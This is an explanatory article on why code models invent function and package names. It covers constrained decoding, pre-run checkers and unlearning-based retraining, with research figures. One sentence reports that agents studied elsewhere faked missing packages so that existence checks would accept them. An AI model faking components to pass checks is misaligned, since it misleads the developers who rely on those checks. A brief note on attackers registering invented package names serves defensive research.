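Search and retrieval give a model the right names, but the model can still write a different one, as it did with `ndx.average`. Developers can reduce fabrication in two other ways. They can check names against a list of those that exist, either while the model writes or just before the code runs, or they can retrain the model to invent fewer names. Checking doesn't change the model, so only retraining can test whether its tendency to invent names can be weakened.

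### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, the model computes probabilities for the next token as usual, but the software rules out every token that would lead to an invalid name before picking one. Chen and colleagues built this into MARIN, which also gives the model file outlines and lists of valid APIs.

Suppose a programmer at the online shop has typed `orders.` and the model has to complete the call:

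1. Static analysis lists the functions that the code can call at this point. Here they are `void_order`, `void_invoice` and `find_order`.
2. The software splits each name into the model's tokens, such as "void" and "_order".
3. It arranges the tokens in a prefix tree, where names that start the same way share a branch. The root leads to "void" and "find", and "void" leads on to "_order" and "_invoice".
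4. The model gives "cancel" a probability of 60%, "void" 12% and "find" 3%. The tree has no "cancel" branch, so the software masks that token, along with every other token outside the tree. It then picks "void", the most likely one left.
5. The software moves along the "void" branch, where the tree allows only "_order" and "_invoice". The model prefers "_order", which completes the name.
6. Static analysis has also recorded that `void_order` takes arguments, so the software masks any token that would close the brackets immediately.

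The model has now written `orders.void_order(` and fills in the arguments itself. It can still leave out the reason argument, because MARIN checks whether a function takes arguments but not how many it takes.

The same name can split into different tokens depending on what comes before it. In CodeLlama-7B, `willReact` starts with a different token after `reaction.` than it does on its own. MARIN therefore splits the whole call into tokens and discards those before the name, because otherwise it could mask the correct token.

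### How much blocking adds to context

With MARIN, an average of about 15% of the 416 project-specific calls from GitHub counted as hallucinated, compared with 55% when the models received similar snippets, a reduction of 73.56%. On the 109 calls from Huawei's internal projects, the rate was about 25% with MARIN and 60% with snippets.

These reductions come from using blocking and better context together. Chen and colleagues also tested each part separately, and the table shows average rates for calls in the first half of a function. The two approximate figures come from applying the published effect of blocking to the measured rates.

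| Context in the prompt | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 69.7% | about 54% |
| Outlines, called functions and valid APIs | about 29% | 17.3% |

Context alone lowered the hallucination rate by about 41 points, and blocking alone lowered it by 16. The two also work well together. With full context, blocking lowered the rate by 11.5 points and raised exact matches with the original code by 9.1 points, so most of the affected calls seem to have become correct. Without context, blocking lowered the rate by 16.1 points but raised exact matches by only 8.5 points.

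The last column is puzzling, because a model that can only write names from the tree should not invent any. The scoring probably counts nearly every call with the wrong name as a hallucination, even if the function exists. Across all 48 combinations of model, method and test set, the shares of calls with the right name and calls counted as hallucinated add up to between 100% and 104%.

If so, most of the hallucinations that remain with MARIN are real functions that were wrong for the task. The same researchers' smaller Huawei experiment uses the same measure, so its rates may also overstate how often the model invented functions.

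### Package names during generation

*PackMonitor* applies the same idea to packages. A parser checks the model's output for an installation command such as `pip install`. Once one appears, the software allows only tokens that can still lead to one of the 706,618 names on PyPI, and it lets a name end only when it matches one of them in full. This would rule out `google-protobuf`, a plausible invention because Python programs import `google.protobuf`.

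Five open models with about seven or eight billion parameters invented between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages they recommended. Blocking reduced this to zero and added between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds per response. Every model still invented some packages with retrieval, which slightly raised the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder.

The count of invented packages is zero by design, because the software allows only names on PyPI's list and any name not on that list counts as invented. Four of the models recommended almost as many packages as before, and CodeLlama recommended more, so they were mostly replacing invented packages with real ones rather than leaving them out. Nobody measured whether the replacements suited the task.

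Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, did not change. But those problems give a model little reason to write an installation command, so blocking would rarely have taken effect. The tests also cover only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not import statements, `requirements.txt` files or the work of coding agents.

### Real names that are still wrong

The `willReact()` case shows how blocking can replace an invented name with a real but wrong one. The valid methods at that point in the project include `getCurrentActivity()`. When CodeLlama-7B was given only similar snippets, it ranked "get" above "will". A prefix tree would allow both, so blocking alone would probably have produced `getCurrentActivity()`, which exists but does not check whether the character will react.

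The probability of "will" later rose from 9% to 99%. Removing the invalid tokens could have raised it to 17% at most, because "get" was still allowed, so most of the increase must have come from the added context.

Calling the wrong real function can be worse than calling an invented one. If the shop's assistant writes `cancel_order`, the program crashes and the error message names the missing function. If blocking invented names leads the assistant to write `void_invoice` instead, the program may run and void the wrong record.

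The mask also provides no output for cases where the model can't identify the function, so blocking prevents invented names without lowering g, the rate at which the model guesses.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) tests blocking in calls to web APIs, which let programs use services over the internet. Code Llama 70B with blocking filled in the right arguments for 72% of synthetic tasks, while GPT-4o without blocking did so for 59%. Even with blocking, more than a quarter of Code Llama's answers were wrong.

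Miranda-Pena and colleagues had less success with rules they generated automatically from the documentation inside Python libraries. They tested three small open models on three benchmarks. The error types they used to measure library hallucinations became rarer in six of the nine model-benchmark combinations and more common in the other three. The share of correct answers fell in six of the nine.

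In one task, a model asked to draw a horizontal stem plot invented the parameter `use_line_collection`. With blocking, it used only real parameters, but none of them made the plot horizontal. The blocking rules identified library calls by the library's name, so they missed the invented parameter in `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=...)` when the code had imported `CountVectorizer` directly.

An incomplete list can do more damage when the software enforces it than when the model only reads it. For example, MARIN's tree may lack `void_order` if the shop's payment file does not yet import the orders module. Blocking would then prevent the model from writing the name, which it could otherwise have guessed or copied from a comment. The software also has to allow names that don't exist yet, because programmers often call a new function before they write it.

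Blocking invented names requires control over how the model picks its tokens. Developers have that control with open models, but with most commercial models only the provider does.

### Checking a call before it runs

A check can also run after the model has finished writing and report the problem instead of choosing another name. StateMirror, the program Shan and colleagues used to check agents' calls, works this way. When an agent tries to run a script containing `from orders import cancel_order`, StateMirror extracts the assumptions that the `orders` module exists and that it defines `cancel_order`. It looks both up in the project without running anything. If the module exists but doesn't define `cancel_order`, StateMirror tells the agent that this name is missing.

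Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 calls from failed runs of four agent systems. It flagged 1,075 calls, of which 94.0% were bad, and found 72.2% of all the bad calls. These shares are its precision P and recall R, and the F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.817

The best of three language models that judged the same calls scored 0.604 and took a median of 17.7 seconds per call, while StateMirror took 1.5 milliseconds.

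More than half of the calls in this test were bad, far more than normal. When bad calls are rare, even an accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms. In the later runs with Qwen3.8-27B, however, nearly all the warnings were right.

The warnings also helped the agents. When warned about each of 100 bad calls, they fixed 95, although seven of those fixes introduced a new problem. In four of the other five cases, the agent replaced the missing name with another that did not exist. Blocking bad calls in advance cut agents' working time by 15.8% and their token use by 11.8% on the affected tasks, but the agents did not solve more of those tasks.

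Unlike a mask, a warning leaves the agent free to search, ask, try something else or create the missing item. When an agent was working on a bug from the web framework Django, its test script imported `repro_app`, which did not exist, and the warning led the agent to write the missing definitions. This was reasonable for a test script. But the agents that Matter studied faked packages in much the same way, and a checker that tests only whether a package exists would accept the fakes.

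### What static analysis can catch in finished code

StateMirror checks an agent's commands and the scripts they run. To look for errors in finished Python code without running it, programmers often use the static tools Mypy and Pyright. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that static tools flagged between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and benchmark.

Some of those flags were correct only by chance. The researchers inspected about 200 hallucinations from each benchmark, recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the code for the right reason, and judged how many cases such a tool could ever catch.

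| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Most that static analysis could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The tools could improve a lot, especially at tracking how data changes as a program runs. For example, the average of one column in a data table may be a different type of object from the average of two columns, and the two types have different methods. If a tool doesn't track the type correctly, it can't check whether the object has the next method in the code.

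The upper limits cover more than invented names, because Miranda-Pena and colleagues also count wrong data types as hallucinations. They traced 36.9% of the ODEX cases and 34.1% of the BigCodeBench cases to tasks that did not specify the input or output clearly. No tool can find such a mistake by reading the code alone. The limit for invented names alone is probably higher, and higher still in languages such as Java and Go, where programmers usually declare types.

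Finding the errors did not make them much easier to fix. When o3-mini tried to repair GPT-4's ODEX answers, the share of answers that ran rose from 57.0% to 68.1% with Pyright's messages and to 67.5% with no static analysis tool. On DS-1000, o3-mini did better without Pyright. StateMirror's warnings may have worked better because they named the exact mismatch and went to agents already working in the project.

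### Retraining a model against its own inventions

Retraining is meant to change what the model writes when nothing is checking it. The 2024 study of invented packages tested this by training models on answers with the inventions removed. DeepSeek Coder's fabrication rate fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on the HumanEval coding benchmark dropped from 72.6% to 45.7%, a loss that arguably outweighed the reduction in fabrication.

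Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with a method called Adaptive Unlearning. It trains the model on its own answers:

1. The model answers a set of coding prompts and lists the packages its code needs.
2. Software checks each package against a copy of PyPI's index and labels every token as part of a real package name, part of an invented one, or other text.
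3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and holds the other text steady.
4. After several passes over the same answers, the model writes new ones, because its inventions change as it learns.
5. When a prompt stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewrites it in different words and training continues with the new version.

Each group of tokens has its own loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

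L = L_real + 1.25 · L_invented + L_other

The losses for real names and other text are the usual ones, which fall as the model gives those tokens higher probabilities. The loss for invented names can be written as

L_invented = log(1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is the invented name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the start, ρ is 1. As ρ approaches zero, so does the loss, and training stops pushing. Simpler methods keep lowering the probability without limit, which can ruin the model's other abilities. The third term matters as well. Without it, an early version became much worse at coding and sometimes produced text endlessly.

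Spracklen and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-Coder models on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented package names. They then tested the models on 40 new wordings of those prompts. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented and the average score on four coding tests.

| Training | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 67.0% | 27.75% | 77.4% |
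| Rewards real names only | 12.06% | 68.1% | 24.08% | 64.0% |
| Penalizes invented names only | 12.42% | 68.7% | 7.11% | 62.0% |
| Both | 2.56% | 68.6% | 6.13% | 73.2% |

Fabrication fell by 88% in the smaller model, and its coding scores stayed about the same. Fabrication fell by 78% in the larger model, but that model lost 4.2 points on the coding tests. A simpler method that only lowers the probability of invented names halved the larger model's fabrication rate, to 13.75%, with almost no loss in coding scores.

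### Why this is evidence about the tendency to invent

The retrained models had no package list, search results or mask during the test, so the measured rate was h₀. Retraining changed the models' tendency to produce invented names, which a mask only hides.

But h₀ can fall because the model guesses less often or because more of its guesses are right. One example suggests that the guesses improved. When asked for a Python web framework that supports the WSGI and ASGI standards, the model at first recommended `wsgi` and `asgi`, which the researchers' check counted as invented. During training, the probabilities of these names fell towards zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose to near certainty. The model still named packages, but it chose real ones, so r rose and g may not have changed.

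This training doesn't reward a model for saying that it doesn't know a package. Spracklen and colleagues mention other work on unlearning that teaches a model to give answers such as "I'm not sure", which would lower g directly.

The test prompts were also close to the training prompts. Although new to the model, each described one of the same 20 tasks, so it probably called for the same packages. The model may have learned which packages suit those tasks rather than a general caution about names. It did learn more than the exact wording, since the rate stayed above 10% when training did not reword the prompts and fell to 3.9% with six rewordings. A test on new tasks would be more convincing.

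Spracklen and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far the smaller model's probabilities had moved from the original model's. The shift was 1.42 for questions about packages, 0.99 for following general instructions, and 0.08 for code. They emphasize the small shift for code, but the shift for instructions suggests that the training affected much more than package names.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) takes a related approach, editing a model's parameters to suppress particular invented packages and keep the valid ones. It defines each case by a prompt, the real packages in the model's answer and the invented ones, so the method also depends on knowing which names are real.

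### Why the method does not carry over to project names

Researchers have tried Adaptive Unlearning only on Python packages, where one public registry lists the names that exist. But if an attacker registers an invented name before training starts, the method will label it as real and train the model to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such names.

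No single list covers the names defined in private code. Training a model never to write `cancel_order` would prevent the error in this shop's project, but it would also stop the model from using the function in projects that define it. The model needs to learn to use a name if the project defines it, and otherwise to search or ask. To teach this, developers could give a model many projects with some definitions removed and reward it for noticing what is missing, which Adaptive Unlearning does not do.

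A company could retrain a model on its own code, but it would have to repeat the training as the code changed. Li and colleagues argue that a model given only documentation uses a private library as if for the first time on every task. They propose keeping a memory of earlier attempts, in which code that ran provides working examples and code that failed shows which mistakes to avoid. For the shop, this memory could record that `cancel_order` failed and `void_order` worked. That would help with the next cancelled order, but the model might still guess when it needed a function it had never tried.
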